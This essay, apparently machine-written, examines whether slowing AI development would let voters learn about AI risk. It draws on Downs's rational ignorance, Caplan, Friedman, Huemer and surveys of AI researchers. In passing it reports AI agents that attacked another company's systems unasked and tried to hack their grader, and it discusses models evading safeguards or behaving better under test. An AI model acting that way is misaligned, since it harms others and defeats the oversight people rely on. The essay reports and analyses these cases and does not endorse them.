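# Voter ignorance and public learning about AI risk

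## The claim that slowing AI gives the public time to learn

AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence systems, including systems that people can no longer control. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a typical list: loss of control, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In a July 2026 example of loss of control, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) belonging to the company OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack into the program grading their work. The damage was small and no one was harmed, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He also worries that AI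 now helps build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Specialists disagree widely about the worst case. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

A slowdown is any deliberate delay or pause in developing the most capable AI systems. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT as they do today. Proposals vary widely in size. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls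 this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further, backing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Washington could already require American companies to slow down, with little setup time. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he expects China to gain from it, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports. Some people who share the worry about AI would slow only the release of finished models and let development continue, as a contributor to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace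 A.I* (2026) argues.

### What advocates of a slowdown say about the public

Advocates of slowing AI give several reasons, and public learning is seldom the main one. Three statements matter most here, and their signers and authors want quite different things from the public.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Bloomberg reported it on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signers call for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which sets two conditions for lifting the ban. Scientists must broadly agree that superintelligence will be built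 safely and kept under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". Even if scientists agreed that a system was safe, the ban would stay in place until the public accepted it.

People can give their buy-in, though, without understanding what they are accepting. The one-sentence statement does not specify how to measure buy-in or whether understanding must come first. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who signed, wants the public to have a much stronger say. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and said that people had found them unacceptable in a poll by his institute. He treats present opinion as decisive. But if people's refusal today counts without further study, it is hard to see why they need time to learn. If it does not count, a later yes from people who know no more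 would be a poor reason to lift the ban. Stuart Russell, another signer, avoids the problem by describing the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, with no role for the public.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported it as a request for help in building the tools for a slowdown, should one ever become necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the text. The signers write that companies, governments and "society at large" may need a way to gain time, so that they can deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort on technical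 and governance tools. They include society among those who may need time, but they don't list public understanding or public consent among the uses of that time.

Some of the letter's backers also made their own statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to settle the pace of AI, and argues that they cannot do so while the public and policymakers lack the necessary information. He wants companies to disclose more about what they are training, how they use it internally and what risks they see. Delay alone would not produce these disclosures. Anthropic, which endorsed the letter, spoke of pacing AI "so society can prepare", which could refer to voters, hospitals or power grids.

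Amodei, in his September 2026 essay, is the most explicit about what the time is for. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that today's models can. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time, which are better-run laboratories, more testing, and research into what goes on inside a model. All of this is work for specialists, and his three steps are for institutions: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

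Near the end of his case for pacing, Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and welcomes the time that a slowdown would give for public deliberations. He does not explain how the deliberations would work or how long they would take. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls an outright stop or pause infeasible and undesirable but still asks for a slower pace. He also returns to disclosure, mentioning that companies improve public oversight when they share detailed analyses of risk.

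People outside the companies put more weight on voters. Rodriguez tells listeners to learn about the options because the eventual rules "will be shaped by what voters understand and ask for". *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes giving the decision to a global citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments. The assembly's members would study the issue so that most people would not have to.

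### What an informed public could mean

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "an informed public", which is partly why they disagree about whether more time would help. The phrase can mean at least four things, and a slowdown might bring about one without the others.

In the plainest sense, the public has learned about an issue when most people know the relevant facts. For AI, that might mean that most adults could say what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or that a slowdown would leave today's chatbots running. Rodriguez thought the second fact worth explaining because many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone shutting down ChatGPT.

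An opinion may also count as informed if the person would still hold it after learning the facts and hearing the arguments, whether or not they ever do. When an Associated Press reporter asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the film *Terminator* and said that people relate to it. Whether his view of AI is informed in this sense depends on whether he would keep it after a month studying the Hugging Face incident and the research around it, not on where it came from.

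A majority can be right even when its individual members are unreliable. In the autumn of 2026, 64% of American adults told the AP-NORC polling centre that AI was developing too fast. Many of them may never have heard of recursive self-improvement, and some will have exaggerated the danger while others underrated it. If the majority was nonetheless correct, a minority with good reasons could have swung the result.

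Voters who cannot follow a safety evaluation may still know whom to trust. They can ask who pays the evaluator and who can remove them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, contrasts the evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies with the supervisors who sit inside banks. The law requires banks to admit supervisors, whereas Anthropic can, on the account Karpf quotes, withdraw the access it has granted. A voter who understood only this difference would know how far to rely on an evaluator's clean report. Finding someone to trust may be hard, though, since about four in ten Americans trust neither political party on AI.

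How much the public needs to learn depends on what the learning is for. If the Statement's signers mean that people should accept superintelligence knowingly, then people need the facts, or at least the opinions they would hold if they knew the facts. To elect legislators who will regulate AI sensibly, voters may only need to know whom to trust. The time needed also varies. News of a dramatic incident can spread in days, but building an inspectorate that people have reason to believe could take much longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

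### The objection in five steps

Critics reply that the extra time would pass and the public would know no more at the end of it. The reply combines several claims, which are easier to test once they stand apart:

1. An individual gains nothing by learning about AI risk.
2. The questions are too hard even for people who try.
3. Public interest fades before the learning is done.
4. So policy that follows mass opinion will be uninformed.
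5. So power over AI should go to those who know.

The claim about gain goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, who weighed the effort of learning about politics against the tiny chance that one vote decides anything. Theusch came close to this argument unprompted when he said that he could do nothing to control AI. The claim is a strong objection to asking for more time, because two more years would not make anyone's vote count for more. But it fails where people have another reason to learn. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the same reporters interviewed, uses AI to prepare assignments and worries about what it does to children. Her work leads her to follow the subject even if her vote never decides an election.

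The claim that AI is too difficult for the public can mean that laypeople cannot follow questions specialists can answer, or that nobody can answer them in time. Delay could help in both cases if Amodei is right that researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, because voters would then face a better-understood problem. Some questions about AI are also easier than others. After an evening's reading, most adults could discuss whether outside evaluators should have legal powers, but perhaps nobody can tell whether two years of alignment work would be enough. A critic who relies on the harder questions undermines the fifth step, because if nobody can know the answers, there is no knowledgeable group to give power to.

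Whether public interest fades depends largely on events. The Observer contributor judged that awareness of AI's risks had reached a new high by October 2026, after Amodei's essay and the endorsements that followed it. Interest could collapse within months, or the next incident could revive it. A successful slowdown might even reduce interest, since fewer startling new models would give newspapers less reason to cover the subject.

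Any of these three claims could be false while the others held, but each leads to public ignorance by its own route, so refuting one gives defenders of public learning only limited help. Even if people had every incentive to learn about AI, the questions might still be too hard for them. The fourth step, from public ignorance to uninformed policy, is weaker. Poor incentives, hard questions and short attention would show at most that most people will not know the facts. Their opinions might still be the ones they would hold after study, their errors might cancel out, or they might follow reliable guides. That step requires ruling out all three possibilities. Governments also do not simply copy mass opinion into law.

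Even a critic who proved that much would weaken some arguments for a slowdown more than others. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want time for security and oversight, so their argument would stand. Amodei's remark about public deliberations would fail, but his main argument, which concerns what researchers could do, would also stand. The objection is most serious for the Statement on Superintelligence, because under its rule an uninformed public could keep the ban in place indefinitely or agree to end it for a bad reason.

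The last step in the argument, from voters' ignorance to rule by the knowledgeable (epistocracy), requires a moral premise. Evidence can show whether people learn and whether policy suffers when they do not, but it cannot settle who ought to hold power. The premise might be that a person's right to a share of power depends on what that person knows, or that only the quality of decisions matters in distributing power. Someone can accept all the claims about voters' ignorance and still reject both premises, just as we can accept that a surgeon knows far more than the patient and still require the surgeon to ask before operating.

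The argument is also missing a factual premise: that the people who know would use the power for everyone's benefit. People whose companies stand to make money from AI hold much of the knowledge about it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere about the risks, but also points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that independent evaluators with the right skills would be constantly tempted to take jobs at the companies they were checking.

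## Why a voter may gain nothing from learning

The first step in the critics' argument, that an individual gains nothing by learning, rests on *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957). Downs imagined citizens who spend time and money only where they expect to benefit, and concluded that they would hardly ever bother to learn about politics. He thought this ignorance was a reasonable response to life in a large democracy, not a result of apathy or a lack of patriotism. Economists call it rational ignorance, which means that a person doesn't learn about an issue because the benefit to them doesn't justify the time and money.

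### Downs's calculation

Downs made the argument in words, but it fits on one line. A voter should study an issue only if

q × p × B + E > C

C is what the voter gives up to study, mostly time. B is what the better election result would be worth to the voter, p is the chance that a single vote decides the election, and q is the chance that studying turns a wrong vote into a right one. E is any other benefit the voter gets from knowing, such as enjoyment or usefulness at work.

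B is multiplied by p because a vote that doesn't decide the election changes nothing. If the better candidate wins by a million votes, someone who voted for the worse one loses nothing by the mistake. The formula includes q because study often only confirms what the voter already meant to do. Study can also mislead, so q is the chance that it corrects a vote minus the chance that it turns a good vote into a bad one.

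Downs accepted that everyone picks up some politics without trying, from colleagues, the car radio or the newspaper at the barber's. He asked whether a voter would benefit from learning more than that. His answer depended on p, the chance that one vote is decisive, which he thought negligible in most elections.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated p a week before the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need its electoral votes by the chance that its popular vote would be tied in that case. The average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest, about 1 in 10 million, in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

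Suppose that a voter needs 20 hours to understand the main arguments about AI risk and values an hour at $20, so that C is $400. Suppose also that the reading has a one in ten chance of correcting the vote, and that the better election result is worth $10,000 to the voter personally. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 60 million, the expected return, leaving enjoyment aside, is 0.1 × 1/60,000,000 × $10,000, or about $0.00002. At $20 an hour, that is worth about three thousandths of a second of reading. To break even on the 20 hours, the voter would need a 40% chance of casting the deciding vote.

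The values of q, B and C are guesses, but the result holds even if they are far off. If the stake were a million dollars and studying were certain to correct the vote, the return would still be under two cents.

Downs allowed that some people have good reason to learn anyway. They may enjoy it, expect a very close election, or want to sway other people's votes or lobby the government directly. A campaigner who can move ten thousand votes has a much larger p, or chance of changing the result, than an ordinary voter. His theory therefore suggests that a small number of people will know a great deal about AI policy and a large number will know only what they happen to hear.

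The majority would nonetheless be better off if most people studied the issues. Downs argued that if most voters knew which policies served them, governments would have to adopt those policies or lose office, and even people who had not studied would benefit. So each person does best by leaving the studying to others, and few people do it. Interviewed by Meyer in *The Ignorant Voter*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin compares the result to air pollution, where one car that burns too much petrol makes little difference but millions do real harm.

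### Voters who care about other people

Learning can be worthwhile for a voter who cares about other people. Suppose the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, and the voter values everyone's gain as much as their own. B is now $340 billion, and the same 20 hours of study return about $567, which exceeds the $400 cost.

A larger electorate shrinks p but also increases the number of people who benefit. These effects roughly cancel, so the return no longer vanishes. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, describes a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that gives a lower bound on p. The proof assumes that the curve showing how likely each vote share is for the underdog has a single peak. If the peak is below 50%, as one would expect for a candidate who will probably lose, the curve can only fall as the share rises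 past 50%. Its height at 50% must then be at least its average height over the winning half, which is 2u, where u is the underdog's chance of winning. A tie takes up a slice of the curve about one vote wide, or 1/n of the whole with n voters, so p is at least about 2u/n. With 100 million voters, this lower bound is 1 in 100 million in an even race and 1 in 250 million if the underdog has a one in five chance.

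The proof covers only elections that add up everyone's votes in a single count, and it does not help where the result is a foregone conclusion. Gelman points out that the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is far below one divided by the number of voters there. *chance vote will decide election* (2016), a post on his blog, estimated that a voter in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania had a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding the presidency that year, and dismissed the chance for voters in Oklahoma and Wyoming. With the figures used here, 20 hours of study are no longer worthwhile for the caring voter once p falls below about 1 in 85 million. The average American's p in 2008 was slightly above that threshold, but a caring voter's p in Oklahoma would be below it.

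Most people value a stranger's dollar at less than their own but more than nothing. The table gives the return on 20 hours of study, at a cost of $400, for voters who value a stranger's dollar at nothing, one cent, or a full dollar.

| Whose gain the voter counts | p = 1 in 60 million | p = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own, $10,000 | $0.00002 | $0.0001 |
| Everyone's, $1,000 each, at one cent in the dollar | $5.67 | $34 |
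| Everyone's, $1,000 each, in full | $567 | $3,400 |

The one-cent voter helps explain why people vote even though one vote hardly ever matters. A one-cent voter who already feels sure which side is better gets about $57 of value from voting, for perhaps an hour's effort. That value does not depend on q. Twenty hours of study is worth only $5.67 to the same person, which is too little to justify the time, so this person votes without studying, as very many people do.

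Downs calls a person rational if they pursue their goals efficiently, whatever those goals are. So whether ignorance is rational depends on how much voters care about others, as well as on the size of p. Downs's claim that ignorance is rational holds for selfish voters, and for nearly everyone in a state where one party always wins, but not for a voter in a close state who gives other people's interests anything close to full weight.

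Somin disagrees, arguing in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that even a perfect altruist shouldn't study in order to vote, because the chance of deciding the election is extremely small. As it stands, that argument is mistaken, because a very small chance of a very large benefit can be worth having. His better argument is that the altruist could help people more surely in other ways, such as giving to charity. The cost of the 20 hours is then whatever good $400 would have done elsewhere. If a charity turns each dollar into two dollars' worth of benefit, that cost is $800, which the $567 no longer covers.

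The other weak point is q, the chance that studying would rightly change a person's vote. The philosopher Adam Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, cites an argument by Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman that the case for voting holds only for a small, unusually well-informed group. Most people might study and still choose wrongly. The problem is worse for AI, because voters also care about taxes, courts and wars, and the candidates may hardly differ on AI. Suppose a better AI policy were worth $10,000 to each American because it removed a small chance of disaster. If q were one in ten, the average caring voter would gain $5,667 by studying, which is a very strong reason to do it. If q were only one in 200, the gain would drop to $283, and the voter would do better to spend the time on something else.

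### Do voters behave as Downs expected?

Somin has collected much of the evidence that voters know little about politics. A large survey of Americans during the 2000 election asked 31 fairly basic political questions, and the average respondent got 14.4 right. About a quarter scored no better than they would have by guessing. In 2004 almost 70% didn't know that Congress had recently added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, the government health programme for older people, although it was the largest new benefit in decades. But 82% knew that the federal budget was in deficit. These figures are more than twenty years old, and none concerns AI.

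According to Somin, Americans' political knowledge barely rose in the six decades after surveys began in the late 1930s, even though schooling expanded enormously and information became plentiful and cheap. If those changes did so little in six decades, an extra year or two seems unlikely to teach voters much about AI.

But the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman uses the flat trend against Downs in Cato Unbound's *Rational Ignorance Can’t Explain Voter Behavior* (2013). He argues that if people stay ignorant because learning costs too much, the plummeting price of information should have reduced ignorance. This conclusion seems too quick, because a selfish voter with $0.00002 to gain won't study even if the cost falls from $400 to $4. The cost of learning also fell less than the price of information because, as Downs had already pointed out, people need time to take in even free information.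 Friedman's argument is stronger against the theory that most voters care somewhat about others. A one-cent voter, who has several dollars to gain, ought to respond when a good explanation shrinks from 20 hours to 15 minutes.

### Comfortable beliefs

Downs's argument is about voters who lack information. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan extended it to voters who believe things that are false. He argued that people hold comforting false beliefs because being wrong has almost no consequences for them, and he called this rational irrationality.

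A builder who wrongly believes that a wall will hold suffers the loss when it falls, but a voter's mistaken belief that a policy will work harms them only if their own vote brings the policy in. In the example above, that risk is worth a fraction of a cent, so a voter can hold any political belief that pleases them with almost no risk to themselves. They will keep it as long as the pleasure exceeds q × p × B, even if the correction is free (C is zero). Caplan's voters differ in this from Downs's, who would accept a free correction.

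The errors should look different too. People who don't know will guess, and if nothing pushes them one way, their guesses will tend to scatter on both sides of the truth. Comfort pushes many people the same way, so a majority can't count on their errors to cancel out. Somin gives a possible case. Americans greatly overestimate what the government spends on foreign aid, which is about 1% of the budget, and underestimate what it spends on Medicare and the state pension. They come to believe that the country could fix its finances without cutting those programmes or raising most people's taxes. That belief is comfortable, but it might also come from hearing a lot about foreign aid, so the one-sided errors don't prove Caplan right about their cause.

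Applied to AI, his theory implies that people with no direct stake will believe whatever suits them. Dismissing the danger is comforting because it leaves their plans for careers and children undisturbed. It may also be the safer opinion to hold at work, if colleagues treat talk of runaway AI as a sign of mental instability. In other circles, people may prefer alarm because it can make them look cleverer than the crowd or fit their existing dislike of technology billionaires. A retired couple with shares in a chip company have a small financial reason to think the worriers are wrong, which is enough when the belief does them no harm.

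Employees of the AI companies are in a similar position, with higher pay. Each may add very little to the total risk, so an engineer can take the salary and believe that all will be well without doing themselves much harm. The theory applies less to the few people whose own decisions could change the outcome, such as the head of a leading laboratory or a president, because their mistakes could do them serious harm. Even if they saw the danger clearly, they could choose to take the risk, since they would keep much of the profit and share the harm with everyone else.

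The weakness of Caplan's theory is that it doesn't show which way the public errs about AI. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can say that the 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast enjoy being afraid, while someone who thinks the danger is grave can say that the rest enjoy their peace of mind. To use the theory fairly, a critic would have to establish which belief is more comfortable, and then show that people drop it when being wrong starts to harm them.

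### Knowledge that hurts

A voter may also avoid information because knowing it would be painful. Philosophers call this motivated ignorance. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, decline the test that would tell them whether they will get it. They decline because they don't want to live with the answer, not because the test is too much trouble.

In the inequality, this adds a downside of learning that begins after the studying is over, so easier explanations can't reduce it. Motivated ignorance also differs from Caplan's idea, because a person who refuses to look may have no comforting belief to protect. A father who changes the channel whenever AI comes up might be unsure whether the danger is real, and want to stay unsure.

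The pain of learning can be private or social. Gibbons mentions people who avoid politics because it makes them anxious, and others who avoid facts that conflict with the opinions their friends expect them to hold. He cites an experiment in which people gave up a chance to win money to avoid reading opposing political views. If they had only wanted to save effort, the money should have tempted them. For AI, the social pain probably depends on whether opinions on the subject become a sign of party loyalty. About four in ten Americans currently trust neither party on AI, so few people may lose friends by changing their minds about it. The social pain could grow during a long slowdown, as politicians take sides.

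### Not knowing that there is anything to learn

Each account so far has voters responding, at least in effect, to costs and benefits. Friedman thinks this misdescribes how voters reason. His reply to Somin in Cato Unbound, *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No*, disputes the assumptions that voters know their votes hardly ever matter and that they therefore decide to learn less than they think they should.

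Friedman disputes that voters know how unlikely one vote is to be decisive. He cites a survey in which 70% of American voters said that their individual votes "really matter", and another in which 89% gave influencing government policy as an important reason for having voted. He adds that few of his students had ever heard that one vote is unlikely to be decisive. He also disputes that voters choose to know too little, because many think they know enough. In a Pew poll of July 2012, four months before the presidential election, 90% of respondents said they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama in order to vote, and 69% said so of Mitt Romney. Friedman argues that such people have no idea how complicated society is, so they never ask what they are missing. He calls this "radical" ignorance, and his central point is that people can't weigh the value of information if they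 don't know it exists.

Somin also uses the 70% figure but draws the opposite lesson, that people may overrate their vote enough to cast it but not enough to study for it. He also told Meyer that most people sense they have little to gain, even without knowing the odds. He suggests comparing how much effort they put into choosing a television and choosing a president. The comparison is not decisive, because a shopper knows that televisions differ and roughly what to ask about them. Friedman could say that voters would also study harder if they knew what to ask.

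Gibbons replied in *Synthese* in 2023 that each side is right about some people. Someone who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plans and looks no further knows there is more to learn and chooses not to learn it. But people can't decide against reading a debate in political philosophy that they have never heard of. Gibbons conjectures that ignorance of basic, well-publicised facts is mostly chosen, and that ignorance of specialist disputes is mostly of the kind Friedman describes.

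He also denies that rational ignorance has to be a conscious choice. People respond to incentives without noticing, so a voter's lack of interest in politics may be an unconscious adjustment to how little they gain from following it. A voter can therefore be rationally ignorant without knowing that they are ignorant.

This reconciles the two theories, but it may make the rational one impossible to refute, since voters' ignorance could count as rational even if they don't know the odds or know that they are choosing. The best test is probably to change the reward and see whether voters learn. Gibbons argues that paying people to pass a civics exam could cure either kind of ignorance, because they would learn from the offer both that there is something to know and what it is worth. He also cites experimental support for payment. Friedman had conceded, in work with Anthony Evans, that direct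 payment is the easiest case for incentives, but he thought such cases were rare.

### What a slowdown could change

Extra time leaves p where it was. The other terms could move, though not always in a helpful direction.

Slower AI progress would probably make learning cheaper, because journalists and researchers would have time to turn 20 hours of reading into two. Chatbots may already do some of this cheaply. Two hours of reading instead of 20 would cut the average caring voter's cost from $400 to $40, against a return of $567. The one-cent voter, with $5.67 to gain, would still need an explanation that takes no more than about 17 minutes. For the selfish voter nothing would change. Slower progress might also make knowledge last longer. Someone who studied the leading AI systems two years ago has to relearn much of it now, but with slower progress the same 20 hours might serve for two elections.

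But somebody has to write the shorter explanations, and Downs warned that persuaders supply only the facts that favour their side, and that people with money can do more persuading than others. AI companies would have as much extra time as anyone, and far more money than most. An easier explanation that leaves out what matters lowers q as well as C.

E is perhaps the most promising term, because it doesn't depend on p. Millions of people now use AI at work, as the Utah science teacher Stephanie Stewart does, and this gives them a reason to learn about it. But that reason covers only part of the subject. An accountant who learns when a chatbot makes arithmetic mistakes has learned little about whether people could lose control of one.

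A slowdown would raise q if researchers used the time to settle questions that now divide them, or if candidates took clearly different positions on AI, so that voters could act on what they learned. Otherwise, voters would have more to read but no better idea of how to vote.

On Caplan's account, more information does little because voters lose almost nothing by holding a comfortable false belief. A slowdown in AI development might prolong this. An accountant who dismisses AI suffers for her mistake when AI takes her job, and a slowdown would delay that. People who avoid the subject out of dread are harder to predict. Some might find it bearable once they saw that governments could act, as people sometimes agree to a medical test once a treatment exists.

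If Friedman is right, extra time alone is almost useless, because voters who think they know enough won't use it to learn. They would first have to realize that they don't know enough. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have made some people realize this, and a government decision to halt a profitable technology might do the same for many more, because it would make them ask why.

Gibbons thinks the difficulty of the facts matters more than whether people have ignored them or never heard of them. With the right encouragement, most adults could learn simple facts either way. He compares answering the hard questions to playing the drums like a virtuoso, which most people couldn't do for any amount of money.

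## Policy questions that no one can yet answer

Critics also claim that questions about AI risk are too hard for the public. They may mean that specialists know the answers but voters don't, that specialists don't know yet but could find out, or that the answers are unknowable, meaning nobody can learn them in time to act. Clear explanations can remedy voters' ignorance and research can remedy specialists' ignorance, but neither helps when a question is unknowable.

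### Two questions about AI

Research can partly answer whether the next model will evade its safeguards. A company's safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, confining it to a closed computer system and monitoring what it does. Few voters could say how well any of these work. The company's engineers don't know either until they test the model, and they can miss what happens during the test. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI researchers running a test in July 2026 found out only later that their models had broken into Hugging Face during it, and the research group METR helped establish how hundreds of agents had coordinated.

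However, no number of failed attempts can prove that a model is unable to evade its safeguards, although one successful escape proves that it can. If testers run 3,000 trials and see no evasion, they can say with 95% confidence that the model evades its safeguards less than once in 1,000 tasks, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of trials. If the model then carries out a million tasks a day, up to 1,000 evasions a day would still be consistent with the test results. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which would be false if the model behaved better whenever it detected a test. So nobody can know that a model will never evade its safeguards, but engineers can often learn enough to decide whether to release it.

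"Would a two-year pause lower the risk of catastrophe?" is much harder to answer. A full answer would compare a world with the pause to the same world without it, and only one of them will exist. If two years pass and nothing goes wrong, supporters will credit the pause and opponents will say it made no difference. The effect also depends on how much safety researchers achieve, whether other countries stop too, and whether companies stockpile chips and race ahead afterwards. Specialists could study each of these separately, but they couldn't observe the whole effect before the government had to decide, and more time wouldn't help because the extra time is the policy in dispute.

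Forecasters can estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe, but there are no records of earlier ones to base the estimate on. Doctors estimating the odds of a heart attack can use the records of thousands of patients.

### Huemer's argument for leaving problems alone

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2012), in *In Praise of Passivity*, argues that ignorance of this kind is normal in politics. He begins with the death of George Washington, whose doctors treated a throat infection by draining more than half his blood. They were respected experts and followed standard practice, but nobody at the time understood the disease. Huemer thinks that voters, activists and politicians are in the same position when they try to cure social problems. His argument, which he did not write with AI in mind, has four main premises:

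1. Voters and politicians know little about policy, and often ignore experts even where the experts agree.
2. On most disputed questions, the experts don't know either.
3. People who interfere with a complex system they don't understand usually make it worse.
4. A government needs a clear justification before it uses force.

He concludes that governments should generally reject a law if experts disagree about whether it would do any good.

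Huemer supports the second premise with a fifteen-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected tens of thousands of predictions from hundreds of political experts. The best experts did only slightly better than chance, and events that they called certain happened less than 80% of the time. Huemer attributes this partly to the lack of experiments. Economists can't create two identical countries in identical recessions and give only one of them a stimulus. He adds that people can think of only a few of the many possible explanations for anything, so they may not consider the true one. He thinks questions of justice are even harder to answer, because philosophers have no agreed theory of justice and no way to test one.

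But experts predict some things better than others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a study of forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on the topics where expertise gave no advantage. Some questions about AI may resemble the spread of nuclear weapons, since only a few organisations can build the most capable models and they all need scarce equipment, but the total risk of catastrophe has no such simple structure.

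The evidence for the third premise is weaker. Huemer quotes the economist Ronald Coase, who edited a journal that published many studies of regulation and said he couldn't remember a good regulation. An editor's recollection is weak support for a claim about most government action. Huemer accepts that laws against murder and theft work, and says they differ from other policies in how much we know about their effects.

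His rule seems to count strongly against a slowdown, because a ban on training large models would be coercive, it would cost money, and experts disagree about its benefits.

The main objection to government inaction is that its effects are also unknown, because companies will keep building more capable systems. George Washington's doctors harmed him by making a large change to a body they didn't understand. If most large changes to complex systems do harm, that is a reason to worry about rapid AI development as well as about regulating it.

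Huemer replies that a government is more responsible for harm it causes by force than for harm it fails to prevent. He imagines a woman at a bus stop who is about to swallow a pill. A stranger who snatches the bottle is to blame if it held her heart medicine, but he isn't to blame for leaving her alone if it held poison. The woman is risking only her own life, though. If she were about to tip an unidentified bottle into the town's reservoir, few people would expect the stranger to prove that it was poison before stopping her. Which case AI companies resemble more depends on how much danger they impose on everyone else, and experts disagree about that. The objection removes Huemer's presumption in favour of leaving AI alone, but it doesn't show that a pause would work.

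### Friedman's case against the experts

Jeffrey Friedman thinks voters are unaware of how much they don't know, and in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) he extended this criticism to experts. He uses "technocracy" for any government that tries to solve people's social and economic problems, whether citizens or experts choose the solutions. He argues that such a government must know which problems are serious, what causes them, which remedies would work, and whether the remedies would do more harm than good, counting unintended harm.

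Remedies usually work by changing what people do, so whoever chooses them has to predict behaviour. Friedman thinks technocracy fails at this because people act on their own interpretations of a situation, which depend on ideas picked up over a lifetime that nobody else can fully know. Two companies facing the same rule may respond in opposite ways because their managers understand it differently. Statistics about past behaviour may not help, since people's ideas may have changed.

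He doubts that more study solves this, because people who know more also become better at dismissing whatever conflicts with their opinions. In Cato Unbound he had already observed that committed ideologues reject opposing evidence because it seems to contradict what any sane person knows. If he is right, an expert's confidence is weak evidence that they can predict what a policy will do.

Friedman's argument barely applies to the question about safeguards, since engineers can run the same model thousands of times and observe the results. It applies directly to a pause, whose effects depend on how companies, researchers and foreign governments respond. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, forecasters disagreed about how soon governments would restrict AI models, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Some thought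 Anthropic's decision to withhold a model called Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that restrictions would come early. Others thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

Friedman favours giving individuals more power to leave situations that make them unhappy, such as a bad job, because they can judge the results for themselves. This could help a worker leave an employer who uses AI carelessly, but it wouldn't let anyone escape the consequences if people lost control of AI. His doubts about prediction could still be right, but they don't settle what a government should do about that danger.

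### How far AI experts disagree

The newest large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it sent the survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the results, published in September 2026, cover 1,580 people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio, reports that the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

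The median doubled from 5% the year before to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%. The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers give very high estimates.

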